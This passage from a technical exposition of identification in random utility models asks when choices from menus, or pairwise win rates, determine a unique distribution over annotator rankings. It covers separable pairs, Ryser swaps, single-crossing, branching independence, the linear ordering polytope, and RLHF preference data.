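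This result covers the logit model, which extends the Bradley–Terry model to larger menus. In this model, people choose x from menu A with probability exp(r(x)) divided by the sum of exp(r(y)) over all y in A. The model adds independent Gumbel noise to each alternative's reward, and this noise can be arbitrarily large, so any ranking of the alternatives is possible.

To see how much this leaves open, suppose the two correct mortgage answers, a and b, each have a reward of log 2, about 0.69, and the two wrong ones, c and d, have a reward of 0. Under the logit model, people then choose a correct answer over a wrong one two thirds of the time, and a and b take the top two places in a third of rankings. In half of those rankings a is above b, and independently, in half of them c is above d. The ranking a, b, c, d therefore has a probability of 1/12.

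However, the choice probabilities don't require independence. They would be the same if everyone in that third who prefers a to b also preferred c to d, which would raise the probability of the ranking a, b, c, d to 1/6, or if none of them did, which would lower it to 0. The other five divisions into a top two and a bottom two allow similar changes.

*Identification in Stochastic Choice* (Caradonna and Turansick, 2026) shows that the rewards in a logit model are unique once the analyst fixes the value of one reference alternative. But a developer who uses a fitted logit model to estimate how often each full ranking occurs is relying on the assumption of independent noise, which choices from these menus can't confirm.

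### What the choice probabilities leave open

Choice probabilities determine how many people prefer a to b and how many prefer c to d, but not necessarily how many do both. Fishburn's example has two populations. In both, half the annotators prefer the brief correct answer to the detailed correct one, and half prefer the brief wrong answer to the detailed wrong one. In the first population, each annotator consistently prefers either brevity or detail. In the second, everyone who prefers the brief correct answer prefers the detailed wrong one.

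The two populations produce the same pooled choices among these four responses, but they lead to different predictions about what one annotator will do next. Suppose each annotator keeps a single ranking, and one of them has just chosen a over b. That annotator will choose c over d in the first population and d over c in the second. Caradonna and Turansick trace the ambiguity to the use of aggregate data, which don't record which choices came from the same person.

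The ambiguity is largest when opinions are evenly split. Caradonna and Turansick give an example in which voters rank four transport policies: regional rail (a), local buses and subways (b), congestion pricing (c) and bike lanes (d). All the voters prefer both a and b to both c and d. If 5/8 of them prefer a to b and 5/8 prefer d to c, the share who hold the ranking a, b, d, c can be anything from 1/4 to 5/8. It can't exceed 5/8 because only that many voters hold each preference, and it can't be below 1/4 because two groups that each contain 5/8 of the voters must overlap by at least that much. If both shares were 95%, the overlap would be between 90% and 95%.

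A failed uniqueness test can therefore matter little in practice. Suppose 1% of all annotators in the earlier population, with shares of 40%, 30% and 30%, switch from b, a, c, d to b, a, d, c. The node {c, d} now has two edges in and two out, so the distribution is no longer unique. But only 1% of annotators prefer d to c, and the choices leave open only whether they prefer a to b, so no ranking's probability can change by more than one percentage point.

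Caradonna and Turansick also describe every distribution that fits the same complete choice probabilities. They use swaps, each of which starts with two rankings that have the same set of alternatives in their top k places. The swap takes an equal amount of probability from each ranking and adds that amount to each of the two rankings formed by exchanging their lower parts. Two distributions produce the same choice probabilities from every menu if and only if a finite sequence of swaps turns one into the other.

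Sometimes a single swap isn't enough. With six alternatives, suppose a third of the population holds each of these rankings:

- a, b, c, d, e, f
- b, a, e, f, c, d
- c, d, b, a, f, e

The first two rankings have the same top two alternatives in a different order, so swapping everything below second place gives a, b, e, f, c, d and b, a, c, d, e, f. The ranking b, a, c, d, e, f has the same top four as c, d, b, a, f, e, and swapping their last two places gives b, a, c, d, f, e and c, d, b, a, e, f. The final population has no ranking in common with the original, and the intermediate ranking b, a, c, d, e, f appears in neither.

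Swaps generate all the alternatives to a fitted distribution, so an analyst can use them to calculate how far any group's share could vary. The linear program for this adds weighted swaps to the fitted distribution and requires every probability to stay non-negative. This can be much easier than searching over all rankings. In the transport example, a distribution over the 24 rankings has 23 free numbers, but the choice probabilities leave only one of them undetermined.

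## The direct test on a fitted distribution of rankings

An analyst who has fitted a distribution over rankings can test whether it is unique without drawing a probability flow diagram. Turansick's second theorem only requires comparing the fitted rankings two at a time. Turansick regards this test as a potential empirical tool because standard methods for finding a representation already exist.

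### The condition on two rankings

In a ranking π, the upper contour set of an alternative x consists of x and every alternative above it. Turansick writes this set as U_π(x). In the ranking a, b, c, d, the upper contour set of b is {a, b}, and that of c is {a, b, c}.

Suppose a distribution ν reproduces the complete choice probabilities. The theorem says that no other distribution does so if and only if the support of ν contains no two rankings π and π′ with alternatives x, y and z such that:

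- x and y are different, and both rankings put both of them above z;
- U_π(x) = U_π′(y);
- U_π(z) ≠ U_π′(z).

By the second condition, the two rankings have the same group of alternatives at the top. They order this group differently, because it ends with x in one ranking and with y in the other. By the third condition, they also order the remaining alternatives differently.

Fishburn's first population, in which half the annotators hold the ranking a, b, c, d and half hold b, a, d, c, meets all three conditions. Let x be b, y be a, and z be c. The upper contour set of b in the first ranking and that of a in the second are both {a, b}. The upper contour set of c is {a, b, c} in the first ranking and {a, b, c, d} in the second. The population therefore fails the test, as it must, because Fishburn's second population produces the same choices.

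Caradonna and Turansick (2024) state the condition more compactly in *Identifying Restrictions on the Random Utility Model*. They call two rankings a separable pair if, for some k, both have the same k alternatives at the top but order them differently, and also order the rest differently. A distribution is unique exactly when its support contains no separable pair. This version is equivalent, although it doesn't require the two top groups to end with different alternatives. If the groups end with the same alternative, we can drop it from both and repeat until the last members differ.

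### Running the test

To compare two rankings, the analyst reads down both at once and checks after each place whether both contain the same set of alternatives so far. The rankings form a separable pair if they differ at some place, the sets later match, and the rankings then differ again. For example, a, b, c, d and b, a, d, c form a separable pair because they differ in first place, both have {a, b} in the first two places, and differ again in third.

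A distribution with m rankings in its support has m(m − 1)/2 pairs of rankings, and comparing each pair takes at most n steps for n alternatives. A fit with 50 rankings of ten responses has 1,225 pairs, so the test takes at most 12,250 steps. It can stop at the first separable pair.

The direct test doesn't require comparing any rankings when the support is very large. Chambers and Turansick prove in *The limits of identification in discrete choice* that if there are n alternatives and an analyst allows only the rankings on a fixed list, complete choice probabilities can always determine the distribution over the list only if it has at most (n − 2)2^(n−1) + 2 rankings. For ten alternatives, the limit is 4,098. A fitted distribution with more rankings than this must fail the test, because the choices don't determine even the probabilities of its own rankings. A support of 4,098 rankings has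 about 8.4 million pairs to compare, which is manageable and usually easier than finding the representation in the first place.

A fitted distribution may not be unique even if it has only a few rankings in its support. Fishburn's population has only two, and a different distribution fits it equally well. Column generation and similar methods tend to return distributions with few rankings. A reader could conclude from such a distribution that the population contains only a few types of people, even when another distribution with entirely different types fits equally well.

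### Swapping the lower parts of two rankings

A separable pair rules out uniqueness for the same reason as branching paths do, because swapping the lower parts leaves every choice probability unchanged. Suppose 60% of annotators hold the ranking a, b, c, d and 40% hold b, a, d, c. Take 40 percentage points from each ranking, exchange the parts below second place, and give 40 points to each of the new rankings:

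| Ranking | Before the swap | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| a, b, c, d | 60% | 20% |
| b, a, d, c | 40% | 0% |
| a, b, d, c | 0% | 40% |
| b, a, c, d | 0% | 40% |

In both columns, 60% of annotators prefer a to b, 60% prefer c to d, and everyone prefers a and b to c and d. The two columns therefore give the same choices from every menu, but the share of annotators who prefer both a to b and c to d is 60% in the first column and 20% in the second.

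The other half of the theorem is less obvious because the analyst looks only at rankings in the fitted distribution, while a rival distribution might use completely different ones. Checking the fitted rankings is enough because Caradonna and Turansick proved that a finite sequence of swaps links any two distributions that produce the same complete choice probabilities. Their 2024 proof constructs the sequence with a procedure they call zippering, which builds each ranking of one distribution from the top down, using pieces of rankings from the other.

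The two populations of six alternatives in the previous section show how this works. The first includes the ranking a, b, c, d, e, f, and we want to build it from the three rankings of the second:

- a, b, e, f, c, d
- b, a, c, d, f, e
- c, d, b, a, e, f

The first of these starts with a, b but has e in third place, where we need c. The probability that c comes directly below the set {a, b} is a Block–Marschak polynomial, so it must be the same in both populations. Some ranking in the second population must therefore put c there, and one that does is b, a, c, d, f, e. Swapping everything below second place between these two rankings produces a, b, c, d, f, e, whose first four places are correct. By the same argument, some ranking must put e directly below {a, b, c, d}. That ranking is c, d, b, a, e, f, and swapping the last two places with it produces a, b, c, d, e, f.

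If a rival distribution exists, zippering reaches it from the fitted distribution through a series of swaps that never make a probability negative. The first swap that changes the distribution must therefore take probability from two of the fitted rankings. These two must form a separable pair, because swapping the lower parts of any other pair returns the same two rankings. So if the fitted rankings contain no separable pair, no rival exists.

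Caradonna and Turansick call these exchanges Ryser swaps, after a 1957 theorem about tables of zeros and ones. Ryser showed that repeatedly exchanging zeros and ones at the corners of a rectangle can turn any such table into any other with the same row and column totals. Different tables can have the same totals, much as different ways of combining a person's preferences into rankings can give the same choice probabilities.

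### Why only the support matters

The theorem's conditions depend on which rankings have positive probability, not on how large those probabilities are. So for any given support, either every distribution with that support is the only one that fits its own choice probabilities, or none is. Changing the shares in Fishburn's first population from 50–50 to 99–1 makes the ambiguity much smaller but can't remove it.

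Turansick's third theorem shows that, with complete data, all the representations have the same support if and only if there is only one representation. So when complete data don't determine the share of people who hold each ranking, they don't determine which rankings people hold either.

One direction is immediate, because a single representation has a single support. The other follows from the proof of the graphical test, where branching paths led to two representations, only one of which included a particular ranking. Different representations can still have the same support. For instance, two different mixtures of Fishburn's populations both include all four rankings.

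The direct test treats every ranking as possible. If an analyst can rule some out using knowledge from outside the choice data, a distribution that fails the test may still be the only one that fits the choices. Chambers and Turansick give an example with the rankings (a, b, c, d), (b, a, d, c) and (a, b, d, c). Suppose a fitted distribution gives them shares of 30%, 30% and 40%. It fails the direct test because the first two rankings are a separable pair. But every rival distribution includes some annotators with the ranking (b, a, c, d). If the analyst can rule that ranking out, the choices determine all three shares. The 30% who prefer b to a must hold (b, a, d, c), the 30% who prefer c to d must hold (a, b, c, d), and the remaining 40% must hold (a, b, d, c).

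### Checking four alternatives at a time

Every failure of uniqueness contains a copy of Fishburn's example. If two rankings meet the conditions of the theorem, both put x and y above z and some fourth alternative w, but they disagree about the order of x and y and about the order of z and w. If we delete every other alternative, x and y are the top two in both rankings and z and w are the bottom two, as in Fishburn's example.

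With complete data, the choices among all the alternatives therefore have a unique representation if the choices within every set of four do. For ten alternatives, the analyst can run the graphical test on each of the 210 sets of four instead of fitting a distribution over millions of rankings. Each test uses a diagram with only 16 nodes.

This check is sufficient but not necessary. Suppose half the annotators hold the ranking a, e, b, c, d and half hold b, a, d, c, e. Going down the two rankings gives these upper contour sets:

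| Places counted from the top | First ranking | Second ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | {a} | {b} |
| 2 | {a, e} | {a, b} |
| 3 | {a, b, e} | {a, b, d} |
| 4 | {a, b, c, e} | {a, b, c, d} |

The sets never match before the end, so the two rankings are not a separable pair, and the distribution over the five alternatives is unique. But if we drop e, the rankings become a, b, c, d and b, a, d, c, which is Fishburn's first population, so the check on {a, b, c, d} fails.

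The fifth alternative, e, lets us follow the two groups from menu to menu. From the full menu, half the annotators choose a and half choose b. If we remove a, those who chose it move to e, while the other half still choose b. If we then remove b, those who chose it move to d. The annotators who prefer b to a must therefore be the ones who prefer d to c. Without e, everyone chooses b once a is removed. When b is removed too, half choose c and half choose d, but the choices no longer show which group chose which.

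A distribution that fails the test on four alternatives may therefore still be unique, so the analyst has to test the whole distribution. This also means uniqueness can depend on which alternatives the study includes. An analyst who leaves out e because nobody ranks it first would lose the information that makes the distribution unique.

### What happens when menus are missing

All of these results assume that choice probabilities are available for every non-empty menu, which Turansick acknowledges is often unreasonable in empirical work. When some menus are missing, passing the test no longer establishes uniqueness, but failing it still rules uniqueness out, because the swapped distribution produces the same choices from every menu, including the ones the analyst observed.

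Even a single missing menu can make the difference. Suppose there are five responses, and a and b are so similar that every annotator ranks them next to each other. Each of the other three can be above or below this pair, and all eight combinations are equally common. Annotators always rank the responses above the pair in the order c, d, e, and do the same with those below it. Now compare two populations:

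- In the first, annotators prefer a to b if an even number of the other responses are above the pair, and b to a if the number is odd.
- In the second, it is the other way round.

If a menu leaves out c, d or e, the missing response is equally likely to be above or below the pair, so annotators who agree on the rest of the order split evenly between preferring a to b and preferring b to a. This holds in both populations. If a menu leaves out a or b, the order of those two doesn't affect the choice. The two populations therefore make the same choices from every menu except the full one. From all five responses, an eighth of the first population chooses a and nobody chooses b, and these shares are swapped in the second population.

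The first population has eight rankings, and no two of them form a separable pair. It is the only distribution that fits the choices from all 26 menus of two or more responses. If the analyst has choices from only the 25 smaller menus, the first population still passes the direct test, but the second population fits those choices just as well.

Pairwise comparisons alone determine much less about the distribution. With only three alternatives, every distribution over rankings passes the direct test, because a separable pair requires at least four alternatives. But if every pair splits 50–50, many of these distributions fit the comparisons. So finding no separable pair in a distribution fitted to pairwise comparisons doesn't show whether the comparisons determine it uniquely.

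Caradonna and Turansick extend their swap result to missing menus by representing each person as a list of choices, one for each observed menu. A swap exchanges two people's choices from a single menu. The new lists may not match any ranking, so to find rival distributions over rankings, the analyst has to look for combinations of swaps whose final lists all match rankings. In the example with five responses, turning one population into the other involves all 16 of their rankings, and comparing the fitted rankings two at a time would never reveal this change.

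## Restrictions on preferences that make the distribution unique

When several distributions over rankings fit the same choices, an analyst can still reach a single answer by assuming that some rankings, or some mixtures of them, never occur. Caradonna and Turansick proved that a list of allowed rankings guarantees a unique distribution exactly when every combination of swaps that changes a distribution also changes the probability of at least one ranking not on the list. Economists have proposed several restrictions that guarantee uniqueness. These restrictions differ in how much behaviour they exclude and in whether choices could show them to be false.

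### Single-crossing along a known order

Suppose a prompt has a short, a medium and a long answer, all correct, and annotators differ only in how much they like length. If we order the annotators from those who like length least to those who like it most, everyone before some point prefers the short answer to the medium one, and everyone after it prefers the medium one. If every pair of answers has such a switch from the shorter to the longer, the population has the single-crossing property for that order of answers. *Single-Crossing Random Utility Models* (Apesteguia, Ballester and Lu, 2017) proved that, for a given order, at most one distribution with this property fits the choice probabilities.

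Win rates alone are enough to find it. If 60% of annotators prefer the medium answer to the short one, they must be the last 60% on the line. Suppose also that 40% prefer long to short and 30% prefer long to medium. These three points divide the line into four groups:

| Part of the line | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| First 40% | short, medium, long |
| Next 20% | medium, short, long |
| Next 10% | medium, long, short |
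| Last 30% | long, medium, short |

The same method works for any number of alternatives. Without the assumption, many distributions would fit these win rates. For example, the win rates stay the same if we move 10 percentage points from the first group to the ranking "short, long, medium" and 10 from the last group to "medium, long, short".

Choices can contradict single-crossing, which requires the win rate of long over short to lie between the other two win rates. If it were 70%, the annotators between 30% and 40% of the way along the line would prefer long to short, short to medium and medium to long, which is a cycle rather than a ranking. For data that include larger menus, Apesteguia and colleagues show that the model is characterised by regularity and a condition they call Centrality. Centrality says that, for any three alternatives in order, if people sometimes choose the middle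 one from all three, removing one end can't change the share of the other end. In the example, everyone who chose the long answer must switch to the medium one when the long one is removed.

This excludes a lot of ordinary disagreement. A single-crossing population can't contain both someone who likes the medium answer best and someone who likes it least. The assumption can also conflict with a Bradley–Terry model. If the short, medium and long answers have rewards of 0, 1 and 2, the model predicts that medium beats short 73% of the time, long beats medium 73%, and long beats short 88%. Under single-crossing, the last figure would also have to be 73%.

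The analyst also has to know the order, and Fishburn's example shows how much it matters. In that example, a is the brief correct answer, b is the detailed correct answer, c is the brief wrong answer, and d is the detailed wrong answer.

| Assumed order | Distribution that single-crossing selects |
|---|---|
| a, b, c, d | half a, b, c, d and half b, a, d, c |
| a, b, d, c | half a, b, d, c and half b, a, c, d |

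Under the order a, b, c, d, the annotators who prefer a to b are the same people as those who prefer c to d, because both groups are at the same end of the line. If c and d are reversed, the annotators who prefer a to b are instead the ones who prefer d to c. The two distributions give identical choices from every menu, so an analyst cannot use choice data to decide between the orders. The analyst could defend the order a, b, c, d because a and c are both brief, but would know this only from reading the answers.

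When opinions are uneven, single-crossing puts the share of voters with a given ranking at one end of its possible range. In Caradonna and Turansick's transport example, 5/8 of voters prefer a to b and 5/8 prefer d to c, so the share of voters with the ranking a, b, d, c can be anything from 1/4 to 5/8. Single-crossing gives 5/8 under the order a, b, d, c and 1/4 under the order a, b, c, d.

### Branching independence

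Suleymanov (2024), in *Branching-independent random utility model*, restricts the probabilities of rankings instead of excluding particular rankings. Among people with the same set of k alternatives at the top, the order of those k must be statistically independent of the order of the rest, for every k and every possible top group. In Fishburn's example, this gives each of the four rankings a probability of 1/4. In the transport example, the share with the ranking a, b, d, c becomes 5/8 × 5/8, or about 39%.

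Every set of rationalizable choice probabilities has exactly one branching-independent representation. To construct it from the probability flow diagram, one starts at the full set and, at each node, follows an outgoing edge with probability proportional to its weight, regardless of the route to that node. No other rule is possible, because branching independence means that the probability of the next alternative in a ranking depends only on which alternatives remain. *Rational Choice Models*, which represents choice models as trees, has a similar one-to-one result for trees with set-dependent branching.

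The logit model's own distribution over rankings is branching-independent, which is why the ranking a, b, c, d had probability 1/12 in the earlier example.

Whenever some distribution over rankings fits the choice probabilities, a branching-independent one does too, so this restriction never makes the fit worse and choices from menus can never provide evidence against it. It is a convention for choosing one distribution from many, and it can describe people badly. If some annotators consistently like brevity, learning that an annotator prefers a to b should change our guess about whether they prefer c to d. The property can also fail when groups are pooled. A group whose members all rank the options a, b, c, d satisfies it trivially, as does a group whose members all rank them b, a, d, c, but an even mixture of the two groups doesn't.

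### Expected utility over lotteries

If the alternatives are lotteries, we can ask people to trade one prize against another, which reveals much more than a choice between the prizes themselves. A person with expected-utility preferences assigns a utility to each prize and ranks lotteries by their average utility. The economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer showed in *Random expected utility* (2006) that, in a population of such people, choices among lotteries determine the distribution of utilities.

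*On the (Non-)Uniqueness of Random Non-Expected Utility* gives a short proof for money prizes. Suppose the prizes are $0, $50 and $100. Only relative utilities matter, so we can set the utility of $0 to 0 and that of $100 to 1. The only unknown for each person is then u, the utility of $50. Now suppose each person holds a lottery that includes all three prizes, and we offer to replace a 10% chance of $50 with a 6% chance of $100 and a 4% chance of $0. A person refuses if 0.1u exceeds 0.06, so the share who refuse is the share with u above 0.6. Varying the terms of the offer gives the whole distribution of u.

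With more prizes, each person has several unknown utilities. Comparisons with one fixed lottery give the distribution of every weighted sum of these utilities. By the Cramér–Wold theorem, these distributions determine the joint distribution of the utilities. Pairwise comparisons are therefore enough to identify the joint distribution, provided the analyst can vary the lotteries freely.

This would resolve Fishburn's example. Suppose each annotator's utilities for a and b differ by 0.1, as do their utilities for c and d. Annotators choose between a lottery with a 50–50 chance of a or c and one with a 50–50 chance of b or d. If the same people prefer a to b and c to d, half the annotators gain 0.1 from taking the first lottery and half lose 0.1, so they split evenly, and adding a very small bonus to the second lottery changes nobody's choice. If the people who prefer a to b prefer d to c, everyone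 is indifferent between the two lotteries, and the same bonus makes them all choose the second.

Gul and Pesendorfer also list the conditions that choices must satisfy, two of which are demanding. People must never choose a lottery that is a mixture of others on the menu, and mixing every option with the same third lottery must leave the choice probabilities unchanged. Real choices often violate the second condition. In problems devised by the economist Maurice Allais, many people prefer a sure prize to a risky larger one, but reverse their preference when the chances of winning each are reduced by the same factor.

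### Beyond expected utility

*On the (Non-)Uniqueness of Random Non-Expected Utility* therefore examines whether uniqueness still holds under theories that allow for Allais's results. It holds under some of these theories but not under others that look very similar.

Choices still determine a unique distribution under disappointment aversion, which adds one number, β, to each person's utilities. The distribution is then a joint one over β and the utilities. If a prize's utility exceeds the value of the lottery as a whole, the excess is divided by 1 + β, so a person with a positive β gives it less weight. The proof requires only the lotteries around mixtures of the best and second-best prizes. In such a mixture, only the best prize has a utility above the lottery's value, which makes the effect of β easy to isolate.

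Uniqueness fails for the broader class of betweenness preferences, which require only that a mixture of two lotteries rank between them. On a diagram of lotteries over three prizes, these preferences have indifference curves that are straight but need not be parallel. The counterexample has two people who share the indifference line through the middle prize but differ above and below it. Swapping the parts of their indifference maps below the line produces two new people and leaves every choice probability unchanged, as in Fishburn's example. For some pair of menus, half of the new population would choose both p over q and p′ over q′, but nobody in the original population would.

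Weighted expected utility lies between these cases. It gives each prize a weight as well as a utility, and the weight changes how much the prize's probability counts. The distribution is unique with three prizes but not with four or more. So a model can have few parameters and stay close to expected utility without being identified.

Even when random expected utility fits perfectly, it may be the wrong description. Lin (2020), in *Random Non-Expected Utility*, constructs a population in which nobody maximises expected utility, but whose choices match those of a population in which everybody does. In both populations, people disagree about which prize is best. The expected-utility distribution is therefore unique only among distributions over expected-utility preferences, and the choices can't establish that people have such preferences.

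### How many rankings an identified model can contain

For ordinary alternatives, Chambers and Turansick calculated how many rankings a restriction can list as allowed while keeping the distribution unique. With n alternatives, the limit is (n − 2)2^(n−1) + 2, which comes from the probability flow diagram. Adding an edge from the empty set back to the full set turns every ranking into a closed loop. With four alternatives, the diagram then has 33 edges. Inflow must equal outflow at each of the 16 nodes, but the last of these equations follows from the other 15, which leaves 33 − 15 = 18 independent numbers. Choices therefore can't separate more than 18 rankings.

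| Alternatives | All rankings | Most in any identified list | Most in a single-crossing list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| 4 | 24 | 18 | 7 |
| 5 | 120 | 50 | 11 |
| 6 | 720 | 130 | 16 |
| 9 | 362,880 | 1,794 | 37 |
| 10 | 3,628,800 | 4,098 | 46 |

An identified list must exclude more than half of all rankings when there are five alternatives, and more than 99.5% when there are nine. Adding an nth alternative roughly doubles the limit but multiplies the number of rankings by n, so the allowed fraction tends to zero. Single-crossing lists are much shorter still, because each step along the line must reverse at least one pair and no pair can reverse twice. The limit does not apply to branching independence, because it allows every ranking and restricts only their probabilities.

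A list within the limit may still not be identified, as Fishburn's four rankings show. Edge decomposability, a condition proposed by Chambers and Turansick, guarantees identification. It requires that in every subset of the list, at least one ranking uses an edge of the diagram that no other ranking in the subset uses. The analyst can read that ranking's probability from the edge, subtract it, and repeat with the remaining rankings. A list that meets the condition can be built by starting with one ranking and repeatedly adding a ranking that uses a new edge. Lists built this way can reach the limit. Some identified lists don't meet the condition. Chambers and Turansick give one with eight rankings of eight alternatives in which every edge used belongs to two rankings, so the analyst has to solve simultaneous equations instead.

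One edge-decomposable list is the Latin square, which contains every rotation of a single ranking:

- a, b, c, d
- b, c, d, a
- c, d, a, b
- d, a, b, c

Each ranking has a different alternative at the top, so choices from the full menu directly give the probabilities of the four rankings. If all four are equal, 75% of people prefer a to b, 75% prefer b to c, 75% prefer c to d and 75% prefer d to a. The distribution is unique within the list, but the majority preferences form a cycle, so no scalar reward fits them. Chambers and Turansick also show that an analyst who knows only that the rankings form some Latin square can identify which one from the choices.

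### Responses written by a language model

Single-crossing is the easiest of these restrictions to defend, but only for responses designed to satisfy it. A developer could ask a model for the same answer in 50, 100, 200 and 400 words and check that all four versions make the same claims. The developer could then order the responses by word count and check whether the win rates contradict the assumption. The responses may also differ in other ways, as long as all the annotators have the same preferences about those differences. In Fishburn's example, correctness causes no difficulty because all the annotators prefer correct answers.

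Responses sampled in the usual way differ in length, tone, formatting and accuracy at once, and annotators may disagree about several of these. If some like long formal answers, others long casual ones, and others short answers of either kind, no single line is likely to describe their preferences. The developer would also have to justify an order for every prompt.

Expected utility suits the purpose of RLHF, because a language model that answers at random from several possible responses is a lottery over them, and training raises its average reward. But annotators usually compare two fixed responses, which doesn't reveal their preferences over lotteries. For that, they would have to choose between, say, a guaranteed mediocre answer and a 70% chance of an excellent one, and a paid annotator who doesn't need the answer has little reason to care about the risk.

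Branching independence needs no special data, but it would rule out by assumption the consistent tastes that a developer may want to find. If the responses don't justify any restriction, it is better to report the range of distributions consistent with the choices.

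## What pairwise comparisons alone determine about rankings

Pairwise comparisons determine much less about rankings than choices from every menu do. With four responses, a distribution over rankings has 23 free numbers, because there are 24 rankings and their probabilities must add up to 1. Choices from every menu determine 17 independent numbers, while pairwise comparisons determine only six, one win rate for each pair.

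| Alternatives | Free numbers in a distribution over rankings | Determined by choices from every menu | Determined by pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| 4 | 23 | 17 | 6 |
| 5 | 119 | 49 | 10 |
| 6 | 719 | 129 | 15 |
| 10 | 3,628,799 | 4,097 | 45 |

Each number in the third column is one less than the limit Chambers and Turansick found for identified lists of rankings, because their count includes the total, which is always 1.

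Each win rate can vary separately, because exchanging two responses that are next to each other in a ranking reverses the comparison between them and leaves all the others unchanged. *Approximating Choice Data by Discrete Choice Models* (2022) uses exchanges like this to work out how many independent numbers a given collection of menus supplies.

### When every pair splits evenly

With three alternatives, choices from every menu always determine the distribution over rankings, but pairs may not. Suppose annotators split 50–50 on every pair of the three mortgage answers: brief (a), detailed (b) and jokey (c). At least three very different populations would produce these win rates:

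| Population | Choose a from all three | Choose b | Choose c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half a, b, c and half c, b, a | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Half a, c, b and half b, c, a | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Half b, a, c and half c, a, b | 0% | 50% | 50% |

In the top row, half the annotators rank the brief answer first and the other half rank it last. In the bottom row, everyone ranks it second. Mixtures of these two populations can give option a any share between 0 and 50% of choices from the full menu. Its share can't exceed 50%, because anyone who chooses a from all three would also choose it over b. *Randomized collective choices based on a fractional tournament* (Sprumont, 2024) uses the populations in the top two rows to show that votes on pairs don't determine how a group would choose from a larger menu.

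All three populations consist of two groups with opposite rankings. People with opposite rankings disagree about every pair, so their votes cancel, and any such couple can replace any other without changing a win rate. With three alternatives, this is the only source of ambiguity, because the comparisons leave 5 − 3 = 2 numbers undetermined and the three opposite couples allow two independent exchanges. A distribution fitted to pairwise comparisons of three alternatives is therefore unique if and only if it doesn't include both a ranking and its reverse. With more alternatives, an opposite couple still rules out uniqueness, but so do other combinations, such as the two rankings in Fishburn's first population (a, b, c, d and b, a, d, c).

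Pairwise comparisons determine some facts about the population, whichever distribution is correct. The average number of responses that annotators rank below a is p(a, b) + p(a, c). This equals 1 in every row of the table, so a comes second on average. The comparisons also determine how often two randomly chosen annotators would disagree about a given pair. But they don't determine how annotators' opinions about different pairs are related, so they can't distinguish a compromise from a response that some annotators rank first and others rank last.

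Comparisons with a fourth response, d, can reduce this ambiguity. Suppose annotators still split evenly between each pair of a, b and c, but prefer a to d 60% of the time and prefer b to d and c to d only 10% of the time each. From the menu of all four, at most 10% choose b, at most 10% choose c, and at most 40% choose d, which leaves at least 40% for a. Removing d can't lower a's share, so at least 40% choose a from {a, b, c}. The comparisons with d have narrowed the possible range for a's share from 0–50% to 40–50%. Sprumont uses this example to prove a general result. Suppose there are four or more alternatives, and a rule uses pairwise votes to predict choices from larger menus. If the rule never raises an alternative's share when others are added, its predictions for some menus must depend on comparisons with alternatives that aren't on them.

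### The linear ordering polytope

We can see when pairs do determine the distribution by treating the win rates as the coordinates of a point. With three alternatives, the coordinates are p(a, b), p(b, c) and p(c, a). Each is between 0 and 1, so the point is in a cube. If everyone holds the same ranking, the point is at a corner, such as (1, 1, 0) for the ranking a, b, c. Six of the eight corners correspond to rankings. The other two, (1, 1, 1) and (0, 0, 0), are cycles, which no ranking can produce.

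Any population is a mixture of rankings, so its win rates are a weighted average of the six corners that represent rankings. The set of all such averages is the linear ordering polytope. With three alternatives, it is the cube with the two cyclic corners cut off, leaving the points whose coordinates sum to between 1 and 2. It has eight triangular faces. With n alternatives, the polytope has n! corners and n(n − 1)/2 dimensions.

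Doignon and Saito define a face of a polytope as either the whole polytope or the set of points where some inequality that holds throughout the polytope becomes an equality. In three dimensions, the sides, edges and corners are faces. Every point in the polytope has a smallest face that contains it. For a point in the middle of a side, this is the side, and for a point in the interior, it is the whole polytope.

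Pairwise comparisons have a unique representation if and only if the rankings at the corners of this smallest face are affinely independent. This means that no corner is a weighted combination of the others, with weights that add up to 1 and may be negative. For example, three points are affinely independent unless they lie on a line, and four points are affinely independent unless they lie in a plane.

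The proof first shows that only rankings on the smallest face can have positive probability. On this face, some weighted sum of win rates reaches its maximum over all rankings, and an average of rankings can reach that maximum only if every ranking in it does.

Each of these rankings has positive probability in some representation. The data point lies in the interior of the smallest face containing it, so a line from any corner of that face through the data point can continue a little further without leaving the face. The data point is then a mixture of that corner and a point further along the line, so some representation gives the corner's ranking positive probability.

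If the corners are affinely independent, only one set of weights on them produces the data point, as with a point in a triangle. If they are not, we can shift weight among them without moving the data point. Averaging the representations from the previous step gives one with positive weight on every corner. A small enough shift keeps all those weights positive and so produces another representation.

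### Win rates with a unique distribution

With three alternatives, every side of the polytope is a triangle, so any point on its surface has a unique representation. A point in the interior never does, because the smallest face containing it is the whole polytope. The polytope has all six rankings as corners, and at most four points in three dimensions can be affinely independent.

Suppose 80% of annotators prefer a to b, 70% prefer b to c, and everyone prefers a to c. Because everyone prefers a to c, the point lies on the side whose corners are the three rankings with a above c, and only those rankings can have positive probability. Only (b, a, c) puts b above a, so its probability must be 0.2. Only (a, c, b) puts c above b, so its probability must be 0.3. The remaining 0.5 belongs to (a, b, c).

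Only an equal mixture of the rankings a, b, c; b, c, a; and c, a, b can produce the cyclic win rates of 2/3. These rates lie on a different side, where a slice removed the corner (1, 1, 1). The distribution over rankings can therefore be unique even when majority preferences form a cycle. Such a cycle rules out a single utility for each response under any model in which the response with the higher utility wins more often.

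Uniqueness disappears if the win rates move even slightly into the interior, though the ambiguity may be small. If each win rate around the cycle is 65% instead of 2/3, the share of annotators who would choose a from all three can be anywhere from 30% to 35%.

With four alternatives, being on the surface doesn't guarantee a unique distribution. If everyone prefers a to b, 12 rankings remain possible, but they lie in five dimensions, where at most six points can be affinely independent. The same is true if the win rates around a cycle of three alternatives add up to 2. No unique distribution over four alternatives can include more than four rankings when the data cover only pairs, compared with 12 when they cover every menu.

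If annotators disagree only about where one response belongs, pairwise comparisons determine what share of them hold each ranking. Suppose everyone prefers a to b and b to c, while 90% prefer a to d, 60% prefer b to d, and 20% prefer c to d. Then d can go in four places, and 10% of annotators put it first, 30% between a and b, 40% between b and c, and 20% last. The same calculation works for any number of responses whose order everyone accepts, plus one whose position is disputed.

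### Testing uniqueness by linear programming

For larger problems, an analyst can find the smallest face without listing the polytope's inequalities, which would be impractical even for eight alternatives. If the win rates are known exactly, the test has three steps:

1. Solve the linear program that checks rationalizability, to find one distribution over rankings that fits.
2. For each ranking, solve a linear program that makes its probability as large as possible while still reproducing the win rates. Keep the rankings whose maximum is above zero, since these are the corners of the smallest face.
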